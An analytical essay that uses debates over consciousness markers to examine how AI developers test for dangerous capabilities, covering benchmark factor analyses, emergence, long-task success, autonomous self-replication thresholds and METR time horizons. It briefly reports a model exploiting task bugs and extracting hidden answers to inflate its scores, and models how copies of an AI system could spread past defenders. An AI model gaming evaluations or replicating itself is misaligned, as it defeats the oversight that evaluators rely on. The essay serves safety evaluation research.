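In *Learning and the Evolution of Conscious Agents*, Jablonka and Ginsburg presented UAL as a marker of minimal consciousness. In *How Minimal Can Consciousness Be?*, Irwin (2022) asked whether the transition was to the simplest possible experience or to a later stage at which consciousness was fully established. Irwin proposed that unifying and differentiating stimuli, selective attention, and a sense of self are enough for minimal consciousness. On this view, the other capacities evolved later and produced the richer form of consciousness that UAL detects.

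Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that Irwin's three capacities already imply all eight hallmarks. For example, to unify a complex stimulus, an animal must combine information from its senses, memory and evaluation. This takes time, so it also requires some form of working memory. If they are right, there is no simpler stage with only three of the hallmarks. But they accept that it is reasonable to ask how rich each capacity must be, for instance how long working memory must last.

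Even if Irwin is right, an animal with UAL would still be conscious, because it would have his three capacities and more. His objection would mean only that consciousness is older than the marker suggests and that some animals without UAL have simple experiences.

### Disagreement about the hallmarks

Higher-order theories of consciousness pose a deeper problem. They hold that a mental state is conscious only if the subject is in some way aware of being in it. Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal, in *The Extra Ingredient*, therefore deny that the eight hallmarks are sufficient. They argue that the hallmarks can occur individually without consciousness. For example, the cerebellum unconsciously integrates movement signals over time, and the immune system distinguishes self from other. They concede that having all eight together might require consciousness, but say Birch and colleagues give no reason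 to believe this.

Birch and colleagues respond by criticising the theory. Suppose someone sees a blue sky but has the higher-order thought that they are seeing red. If they experience blue, the thought seems to make no difference. If they experience red, the thought determines the experience, but people can see about a million colours and have concepts for only a tiny fraction of them. This is a serious problem for theories that rely on such thoughts, but less so for a version in which the higher-order state only marks a perception as reliable. Birch and colleagues say their framework is consistent with that version.

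The philosophers Masciari and Carruthers raised the related problem that even if the hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness in their full human form, researchers may disagree about whether much simpler versions are. Birch and colleagues reply that removing the parts of human thought that experience does not seem to need leaves something like their model. They cite language as an example, because people who temporarily lost it through brain damage later report having been conscious. They admit that the evidence is weaker for other abilities, such as understanding what others think.

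Gottlieb adds that these disagreements limit how widely researchers can accept the marker. Global workspace theory supports a connection between trace conditioning and consciousness, but most higher-order theories do not, and neither does the usual form of recurrent processing theory, which explains visual experience by feedback within the brain's visual areas. Gottlieb thinks most higher-order theorists would deny that a fruit fly is conscious even if it had a global workspace. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch makes the weaker claim that conscious perception makes a cluster of abilities easier. Gottlieb argues that the weaker claim does not solve the problem, because theorists who accept it may still disagree about which abilities belong in the cluster.

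### Lessons for the method

The method was meant to let researchers agree on a marker without agreeing on a theory. This works fairly well for life, because biologists can examine a bacterium's membrane and metabolism directly, whatever they think life is. Nobody can examine an animal's experience this way. Markers are most useful for states that people cannot observe directly, but those markers are also the hardest to check. Researchers can compare UAL with reported experience only in humans, and extending the marker from humans to bees depends on the argument that UAL requires the hallmarks and that the hallmarks are sufficient. Critics dispute both claims.

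When a marker consists of several abilities, researchers need to test for all of them together, especially if some can occur without the state it marks. Defining UAL by five features instead of three makes it less likely to occur without consciousness, but experimenters then have to demonstrate more before attributing UAL to an animal.

The proposal has still been useful as a guide to research. Its proponents stated what would count against it and identified specific experiments, such as testing honey bees for second-order conditioning with new compound stimuli. Birch thought the work would be worthwhile even if the link to consciousness turned out to be wrong, because it would produce a detailed account of how learning evolved. That is a good reason to investigate a proposed marker, but using one to decide which animals are conscious requires much stronger evidence.

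## Whether the inference still works for artificial systems

The second premise of the inference, that any system with the marker has all the hallmarks, is easier to defend for animals than for machines. Nobody designed a bee's learning, so every ability it depends on must be somewhere in the bee. But engineers can choose what to build, and they might produce the marker without most of the hallmarks.

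### A marker for living organisms

Birch and colleagues expected critics to raise AI as a counterexample to UAL. They accept that people might one day design a machine that has UAL but lacks a body and the hallmarks of consciousness. Such a machine would be a derived implementation, like a computer virus, so it would not refute the marker. But finding UAL in it would show only that conscious beings had existed somewhere, and its designers would already know that.

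The first premise doesn't cover machines either. Birch and colleagues claim only that the hallmarks suffice for consciousness in living organisms, so a robot with all eight would fall outside the claim. To conclude that the robot is conscious, someone would have to argue that, in machines, UAL requires the hallmarks and the hallmarks are enough for consciousness.

Jablonka and Ginsburg kept the restriction to living organisms in *Consciousness*. They also describe cases where a sign of consciousness in one thing is evidence about something else. Some orchids, for example, mimic female bees in great detail, which could evolve only because male bees can tell good imitations from poor ones. On their theory, the orchid's pattern is evidence that bees are conscious, not that orchids are. A chatbot's fluent account of pain may likewise be evidence only about the people who wrote its training text.

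According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Ginsburg and Jablonka also allow that a robot with UAL might not be conscious if it lacks some other essential biological feature. They do not specify the feature, which makes the restriction hard to test. But Schwitzgebel gives good reasons for caution. Tiny programs that people generally don't regard as conscious seem to meet the criteria of most theories of consciousness. He also says that applying a theory based on animals to an AI system might be like applying a theory of animal biology to a computer chip.

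The restriction combines two conditions, being alive and having evolved, which engineers may be able to separate. Levin (2021), in *Unlimited plasticity of embodied, cognitive subjects*, suggested applying the UAL framework to bioengineered organisms with no evolutionary history. These would be alive, but their ability to learn might come partly from their designers. A robot might also come close to being alive. Some researchers link consciousness to autopoiesis, in which a system continually makes and repairs its own parts. Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that seeks out energy, discards defective parts and builds new ones from local materials. If that is enough for life, the restriction would admit some machines, though not a language model running in a data centre.

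### Whether general learning needs a living design

Ginsburg and Jablonka also co-wrote a paper suggesting that engineers could not get the learning without much of the rest. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, started from the failure of AI researchers to build an agent with domain-general learning, which is learning that isn't confined to one kind of problem. They argued that:

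- a machine capable of domain-general learning would need the architecture of UAL;
- this architecture would need high sensitivity to the environment and an ultimate value, such as self-persistence, that gives a shared context to everything the machine does and learns;
- building such a machine might require "soft" materials that respond to a wide range of conditions, as well as a body and behaviour that develop together in stages.

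The second premise depends on this kind of claim about requirements. The claim would also matter for safety, because if the ultimate value had to be self-persistence, evidence of general learning would also be evidence of a drive to keep operating.

AI systems have since become much more general without soft materials or bodies. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that language models, image generators and game-playing programs all learn in the same basic way. A network starts with almost no information about its task, and training adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to targets. Domains differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce those targets. Ordinary text requires almost no work, since a language model can practise predicting the next word, but other tasks require elaborate intermediate calculations.

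Bronfman and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody has yet built the kind of learner they described. UAL continues throughout an animal's life, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after deployment. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) describes the deployed network as "dead" and adds that human babies, and even far less intelligent animals, learn from much less data. The 2021 claim may therefore still be true of animal-like learning, but it gives evaluators no reason to expect that a machine without such learning will have only narrow abilities.

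An animal's ability to learn and the results of its learning are in the same body. AI developers can separate them by training a network once and distributing copies that contain a great deal of knowledge but learn little. A test of that knowledge is therefore poor evidence of how well a copy can keep learning.

Earlier arguments about what machines would need have also fared badly. Rothschild recalls that in 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn saw learning by statistical modelling as a major limitation of neural networks. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why such networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Neural networks now beat people at chess and Go and solve Mathematical Olympiad problems. Rothschild accepts that how systematic their thinking is remains debatable. But these philosophers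 underestimated what networks could achieve without the rules they thought necessary. A transition marker depends on the same kind of claim about what is necessary.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, make a milder case for copying life. They want engineers to borrow principles from biology, such as building systems from active parts and continually reconstructing their abilities. For example, tadpoles with eyes transplanted onto their tails can learn visual tasks, even though the eyes connect to the spinal cord rather than directly to the brain and tadpoles did not evolve with such a body. Pezzulo and Levin think that artificial systems still lack this flexibility. They may well be right that biology offers a good way to achieve it, but a transition marker would require the biological way to be the only one.

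### What a system can do

A safety evaluator might reply that none of this matters, because they care about what a system can do, not what it is. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) supports this view for existential risk, which here means the possibility that an AI system could wipe out humanity. He argues that people who think conscious AI would necessarily bring this risk are confusing consciousness with intelligence.

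The restriction to living organisms is irrelevant for dangerous capabilities. A computer virus isn't alive, but it can still shut down a hospital. If a set of abilities is enough to carry out an attack, it doesn't matter whether the attacker is an organism or a machine, or whether its abilities came from human designers. The first premise is therefore easier to defend for dangerous capabilities than for consciousness.

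However, the reply does not defend the second premise. An evaluator who infers from one behavior that a model is capable of another needs a reason to connect the two, and that connection may depend on how the model works internally. The reply also leaves out the system's objective. By VanRullen's definition, an existential threat requires both the capability and the objective, and a capability threshold covers only the capability.

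### Direct tests and proxies

A direct test samples the dangerous ability itself. For example, evaluators could test whether a model can break into corporate networks by building realistic practice networks and letting it try. If it succeeds without help, they know it can break into networks of that kind, and they don't need a theory of which abilities hacking requires.

A proxy measures something evaluators believe is connected to the dangerous ability, such as answers to exam questions about network security. The exam is a transition marker only if no system could pass it without being able to hack. If past systems that passed could usually hack too, the exam is only a correlate.

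Direct tests have their own problems. A practice network may be easier to attack than a real one because nobody is watching for intruders. Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. If a model fails all of 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a thousand attempts would produce almost 60 successes. Evaluators can reduce these problems with more attempts and more varied tasks, without assuming that abilities appear together.

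But some abilities, such as making a biological weapon, are too dangerous to test directly, and others, such as running a research programme for a year, take too long. A system may also fail a direct test until the ability is complete, so the test gives no early warning. In these cases developers have to use proxies and need some version of the second premise.

Many convenient proxies come from tests designed for people. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually also talk to a patient and notice when an answer makes no sense, so the exam does not have to test these abilities separately. A model may pass without them, or because its training data included the questions. Chess is a more extreme case, since a chess program may be able to do nothing except play chess, while a strong human player can also learn to cook.

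The second premise is most secure when it follows from the task itself. Any program that moves to another computer and starts running there unaided must have gained access, transferred its files and launched them, however the program works. But observing the move then amounts to a direct test of those three abilities. Irvine raised the same objection to UAL. For a safety evaluator, testing the abilities directly is hardly a defect, since the test is still sound, but it provides no evidence about abilities the program did not use.

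A proxy saves effort only if it provides evidence about abilities it does not directly test, and evaluators have to check that it does. Schwitzgebel describes a similar problem in the history of the thermometer. Scientists had no better thermometer to check the first ones against, so they compared rough measures with each other. Fluids that expanded with heat could correct people's sensations, for example when a lukewarm object felt cold to a hand that had just been in warm water. Some philosophers hope to measure consciousness by gradually refining rough measures in the same way. AI evaluators are in a better position because they can compare a proxy with direct tests on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. They still have to assume that the tasks are similar enough for the proxy to work on the dangerous one too.

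### Evidence that AI abilities go together

A proxy would be more trustworthy if AI abilities formed a natural cluster, as the five features of UAL are meant to do. Researchers have used factor analysis and principal components analysis, which summarise many scores with a few underlying quantities, to look for patterns in benchmark scores. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single quantity can account for most of the differences in their scores.

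*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that three components captured about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which the paper calls "general capability". The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who tried to group tests by the abilities they were supposed to measure but could not get an acceptable fit. A model with one general factor that affected every test and one narrower factor fitted better. The average loading on the general factor, meaning the correlation between a test score and the factor, was 0.81. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that score that the factor accounts for,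 so 0.81 corresponds to about 66%, in line with the 65.6% that Ilić and Gignac reported.

More recent data also fit this pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks across 156 models and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation, with every benchmark loading above 0.76 on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigned each model a single capability number and found that it predicted benchmark scores well.

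These results give developers good reason to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities when a new model improves sharply on ordinary benchmarks, because it has probably improved in other ways as well. But a general factor that accounts for 75% of the variation still leaves room for large differences. If scores followed a bell curve, about 95% of models with exactly average general ability would score between the 16th and 84th percentiles on a typical benchmark.

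The number of factors also depends on the models and tests that researchers choose. *Quantifying construct validity* describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51, so each could account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

A strong general factor may also reflect a lack of variety in the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets its result as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes more basic and distinct cognitive tasks instead. Its analysis required benchmarks with scores for more than a hundred models, which favours popular ones. Developers have a strong incentive to do well on all of these, which could make abilities look more closely connected than they are.

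### Uneven abilities

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a single number cannot fully describe a model, because one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images. It cites an analysis by Burnham (2025), who used much the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which was common among Claude models at the time.

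In the 2024 study, coding and mathematics belonged to the same component after general capability, but in Burnham's analysis they pointed in opposite directions. The studies used different models and benchmarks, so this difference does not prove that the connection between these abilities changed. But one component resembles a single company's products, which suggests that the pattern depends partly on how developers train their models.

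Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against linear models of intelligence, which place every system on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Even in animals, related abilities aren't always equally developed. Pezzulo and Levin suggest that a honey bee, for example, might navigate over relatively long distances but plan only a short time ahead.

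For AI research, the most important unevenness may be between verifiable and open-ended tasks. A verifiable task has a result that is easy to check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most evaluations of whether AI could automate AI research use verifiable tasks, on which models have improved rapidly. But when frontier agents produced whole research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

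Those early results do not show how long the gap will last, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models and scaffolds. Even so, the gap is a serious problem for any proxy based only on verifiable tasks. A human researcher who solves very hard technical problems can often judge which questions are worth asking, but an evaluator can't assume the same of a model.

Rothschild's account of training suggests one reason for the gap. Networks learn well when developers can give them precise and practical feedback. Such feedback is easy to give when a computer can check the answer, and much harder when the task is to come up with an interesting research question. Two abilities that usually go together in people may therefore improve at very different rates in a model if one is easier to score. The gap could close quickly if developers found a good way to score open-ended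 work.

### Models trained in a different way

Even a strong correlation among past models is not enough for a natural cluster, which also requires overlapping mechanisms. For example, taller children tend to have larger vocabularies because they tend to be older, but making a child taller would not teach them any words. For AI models, computing power could be the shared cause, as age is for children. In the 2024 study, the main components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute within each family of models.

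A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model's score on each of ten benchmarks is the sum of the influence of compute, which affects all ten equally, and an influence specific to that benchmark. If compute contributes three times as much variance as the specific influence, any two benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.75, and a single factor will account for 75% of the variation, the same percentage as in the analysis of 156 models. Yet the abilities in the example share no mechanism except their dependence on compute, and the correlation would disappear among models trained with equal compute. Real abilities surely overlap more than this, but the percentage alone can't be used to measure how much more.

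The models in these analyses are also not independent. Developers often release several versions of the same model, and competing companies train on much of the same text. Biologists who find two traits together in a hundred related species have to consider whether all the species inherited both traits from one ancestor. Likewise, a hundred language models trained in similar ways provide less evidence about a differently trained model than a hundred independent models would.

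Birch and colleagues claim only that animals in the wild need the elements of UAL together, not that the elements "logically imply each other". A language model has no such environment that requires its abilities to occur together. A developer can train it heavily in one skill and neglect another, or let separate software handle memory and planning.

Comparing benchmark scores across models is like checking whether abilities occur together in the same species, one of three tests that Birch and colleagues proposed for a natural cluster. The other two, which look at development and damage, should be easier to carry out on AI systems than on animals. Researchers can save copies of a model throughout training and see when each ability appears. They can also train a copy on a harmless skill and check whether a related dangerous skill improves, or remove one skill and check whether the other gets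 worse. If the two skills changed together in models trained by several different methods, a test of the harmless skill would be a much better proxy for the dangerous one.

Without such evidence, a new training method could make a proxy misleading in either direction. A model trained intensively on a proxy skill might look dangerous when it is not. A specialised biology model might do poorly on general benchmarks but still give an attacker valuable help. A developer who relied on its general score could then release it without the necessary safeguards.

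## Whether dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly or gradually

A transition marker is useful only if there is a transition to detect. If models' ability to do AI research rose steadily from slight to superhuman, for example, there would be no natural threshold, and developers would have to choose where to set one.

People who argue about whether AI capabilities arrive suddenly often mean different things. They may mean a jump in skill, where a new model is far better at a task than the last one. They may also mean a jump in a test score, which can come from how evaluators grade the test. Or they may mean a jump in consequences, such as a first successful attack, which can follow from a small gain in skill.

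### The debate over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues started the modern debate with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities appeared the same way, tests of smaller models would give no warning.

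Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, performance improved smoothly with size. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing harsher scoring rules.

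All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual gains look sudden. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible, and Wei and colleagues had already noted that this kind of scoring could hide gradual gains.

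Partial credit tracks skill better than all-or-nothing scoring, but skill isn't always what an evaluator needs to measure. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, so an evaluator testing whether a model can get into an account should use all-or-nothing scoring, and add partial credit if they also want to know how close the model is.

A recent test shows the value of both counting models' successes and grading the quality of their work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) asked models to design new AI evaluations for METR. METR staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so a count of useful evaluations would show no progress. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that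 every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar".

Broad measures of progress in 2025 and 2026 mostly show fast but fairly continuous improvement. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. By August, progress on software tasks was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps, even though developers had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI later found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up. An acceleration is easier to plan for than a jump because it unfolds over several models.

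This evidence is weaker for any single dangerous skill. A broad measure averages over many tasks, so one ability could appear suddenly and barely change the average.

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the scale. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units like that. One more point on a benchmark may mean a small gain in ability or a large one. Scores can still be good evidence that one model is better than another, but a steep rise in scores does not prove that ability jumped.

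### Long tasks

Dangerous projects usually have many steps. To rob a company through its computer network, an attacker may have to find a way in, steal passwords, move between machines and avoid detection. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model completes each step 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will finish the task about 0.5% of the time (0.9<sup>50</sup>). If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it will finish about 60% of the time.

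The table shows how often a model would finish a short and a long task if its failure rate per step kept halving.

| Failure rate per step | Finishes a 10-step task | Finishes a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 94% | 73% |

An evaluator who tested only the long task would at first see almost no success. After the model's error rate had halved three times, it would succeed more than half the time. This steady improvement would still seem abrupt to anyone the model could be used against. The short task gives much earlier warning because the model already completes it 35% of the time when the long one seems out of reach. Developers who want a buffer should therefore test parts of a dangerous task as well as the whole.

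Real tasks are less regular than this. A model that learned to catch and fix half its mistakes would move from the first row of the table to the second, and its success rate on the long task would rise about fifteenfold. One new behavior, such as checking its own work, could therefore greatly improve a model's performance on long tasks.

Success on a task can also rise abruptly once a model learns the one step that was holding it back, and an average score for all the steps would give little warning. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models designed plasmids, the small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. The models could find the necessary sequences in online databases but struggled to put them together in the right order.

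Better scaffolds can also remove the obstacle after a model's release. According to AISI, the best scaffolds in late 2024 had an almost 40% higher success rate on a software benchmark than the best models in a minimal scaffold.

The success rate at which a model becomes dangerous depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. With a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need 194 attempts on average. That may be no obstacle if each attempt takes few resources and goes unnoticed, in which case the model in the first row of the table is already dangerous. If one failed attempt would alert the police, the attacker needs a much more reliable model.

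Steady progress can also abruptly change who wins a contest. A chess player rated 250 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 81%. Chess programs have gained roughly 50 points a year over several decades. At that rate, a program that starts 250 points behind a human player will be 250 points ahead ten years later, and the human's expected score will have fallen to about 19%. The same could happen between AI attackers and the people defending against them, although defenders can also improve or use AI.

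### Copies that make copies

Some consequences have a real threshold even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. Autonomous replication is the clearest case. Let R be the average number of new copies each running copy of a system makes before someone stops it. Epidemiologists use a similar number to describe how a disease spreads.

If R is 0.9, one copy leads on average to 0.9 copies in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after that, and so on. The total, including the original, averages 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 copies before the system dies out. If R is 1.1, each generation is on average 10% larger than the last, and after 50 generations it is about 117 times the original size (1.1<sup>50</sup>). A slight improvement in the model's ability to copy itself could therefore turn a small incident that dies out by itself into one that keeps growing.

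These figures are averages, and chance matters a lot while there are few copies. If the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent random events, a system with an R of 1.1 that starts from a single copy will die out about 82% of the time. If it starts from ten separate copies, all ten lines will die out only about 14% of the time. An escape that dies out is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

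R, the average number of new copies each running copy makes before it is shut down, depends on the defenders as well as the model. Suppose each running copy makes a new one every ten days. If defenders take an average of nine days to find and shut down a copy, R is 0.9. If they take eleven days, R is 1.1, even though the model is the same. Cloud companies could lower R by checking who their customers are, while a growing number of poorly secured computers would raise it.

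Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends on the defences against it as well as on its own capabilities. Evaluators can measure how well a model copies itself in a test network, and success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But even a perfect score would not show that R is above 1 on the real internet, where people are trying to stop the copies. A model that developers had correctly judged to be below the threshold could also cross it later if defences got worse.

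Growth can be slow even after R crosses the threshold of 1. With an R of 1.1 and one generation a day, 117-fold growth would take about seven weeks. With one generation a month, it would take more than four years, which would give defenders time to bring R back below 1.

### Research that speeds up research

AI research has a similar threshold if better AI helps researchers build still better AI. Suppose an improvement speeds up research enough to produce a second improvement *r* times as large, which produces a third in the same way. If *r* is 0.5, the improvements add up to twice the first one, and the process fades. If *r* is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first one. If *r* stays above 1, each improvement is larger than the last until something else limits progress, such as a shortage of computing power.

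As with R, the threshold depends on the model and also on how many experiments the company can run, how much harder discoveries become once researchers have made the easy ones, and which parts of the work still need people. Either a small gain in research skill or a large new data centre could push *r* past 1.

A speed-up does not by itself show that *r* is above 1. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put recent progress at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In this simple model, an *r* of 0.5 doubles the pace, and an *r* of about 0.67 triples it. But *r* may rise as models improve, so the trend matters as much as the current value.

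### METR's time horizon

When a capability has no obvious threshold, a continuous measure can show how far it has advanced and how fast it is changing. The best-known example for AI agents is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates a model's time horizon. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

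A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do everything a person could do in two hours. For example, GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

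Horizons have since grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. According to Faisal, by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The pace has also increased. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025, and Faisal puts it at about 3.6 months (110 days) for the latest update.

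A steady trend helps developers plan. Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before models reach a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon is about two doublings away, so at the current pace the developer has about seven months to prepare them.

The accuracy of that estimate depends on the starting figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the developer in the example could have as little as three months or as much as twelve.

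The most capable models are the hardest to measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until recently take people 16 hours or more, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the 2025 pace, the estimate for Anthropic's models would have risen from 5 hours to a little over 7 by the time Opus 4.6 was released. The 12-hour estimate looks like a jump, but 7 hours is within the interval, so it is impossible to tell from this data whether there was one.

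Longer tasks are expensive to add. Having two people each complete fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR's November update includes longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates.

Cheating can distort the results even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and broke the rules of some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference between the lowest and highest figures equals more than 16 months of progress. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

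Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale may not represent equal gains in skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved at a steady rate, its time horizon would rise quickly from 3 to 30 minutes and would seem to jump.

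Results on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. OpenAI acknowledged in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

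The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because employees sometimes request impossible tasks. If more than 20% of requests at every task length were impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 80% success. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as evidence that a model can replace a researcher for a week.

### When a yes-or-no marker fits

A yes-or-no marker makes most sense when it matches a real threshold, such as an R of 1. Tasks that fail completely if any part is missing also have such thresholds. AISI, for instance, scores laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. Crossing that cutoff matters more than gaining a point elsewhere on the scale, because it separates protocols that could work from those that couldn't.

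If the threshold depends on the surroundings, developers have to state those conditions along with the marker. For example, someone could test the claim "R is above 1 against today's defences", at least in a simulation, but would have to test it again when the defences changed.

Even then, a graded measure gives better warning. A developer who estimated R at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for three successive models would have good reason to act before the fourth.

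A level on a curve is better for capabilities without a natural break. Someone who finds software vulnerabilities slightly faster can probably do slightly more damage, and nothing special happens at a horizon of 8 or 40 hours. A threshold at either level would be a choice, like a speed limit. Driving does not suddenly become dangerous just above the limit, but the limit is useful because drivers know it in advance and the police can check it. Developers can likewise announce a level in advance and set it well below the point where they expect serious harm. But reaching that level would not be a transition marker, because it would not show that any transition was complete.

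Developers can use a capability curve to predict a dangerous ability only if the trend continues. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated time horizons aggressively over the next six months and concluded that further development would pose a low risk if trends held. It could not rule out a sharp break from the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. Developers could still detect a dangerous ability after such a break by using a marker that a model can reach only if it has that ability. Developers who rely on a curve therefore also need to test directly for dangerous abilities, especially after a major change in how they train their models.

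## Testing for open-ended learning

An AI system that keeps learning after release could gain a dangerous ability that it lacked when its developer tested it. Open-ended learning is therefore an important candidate for a threshold, but "learning" can mean several things in an AI agent:

- Learning within a session: the model uses what it has seen since the session began. Its weights stay the same, and what it learned disappears when the session ends.
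- Lasting learning: earlier sessions improve later ones, either because the system stores notes and programs or because further training changes its weights.
- Open-ended discovery: a system, or a population of systems, keeps producing new knowledge or skills without running out.

A useful threshold would require both lasting learning and open-ended discovery. A system would cross it if, over a stated period, it kept gaining skills from its own activity, retained them across sessions and showed no sign of levelling off, without people choosing its lessons or retraining it. Evaluators have to state a period because no test can run forever.

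### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offered a formal definition of open-endedness. A system is open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of things it produces both novel and learnable. These things, which they call artifacts, could be aircraft designs or successive versions of an agent. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after studying the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. Then:

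- The system is novel if, for every t and every later artifact T, there is a still later artifact T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has studied, something harder to predict is still to come.
- The system is learnable if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Studying more artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict.

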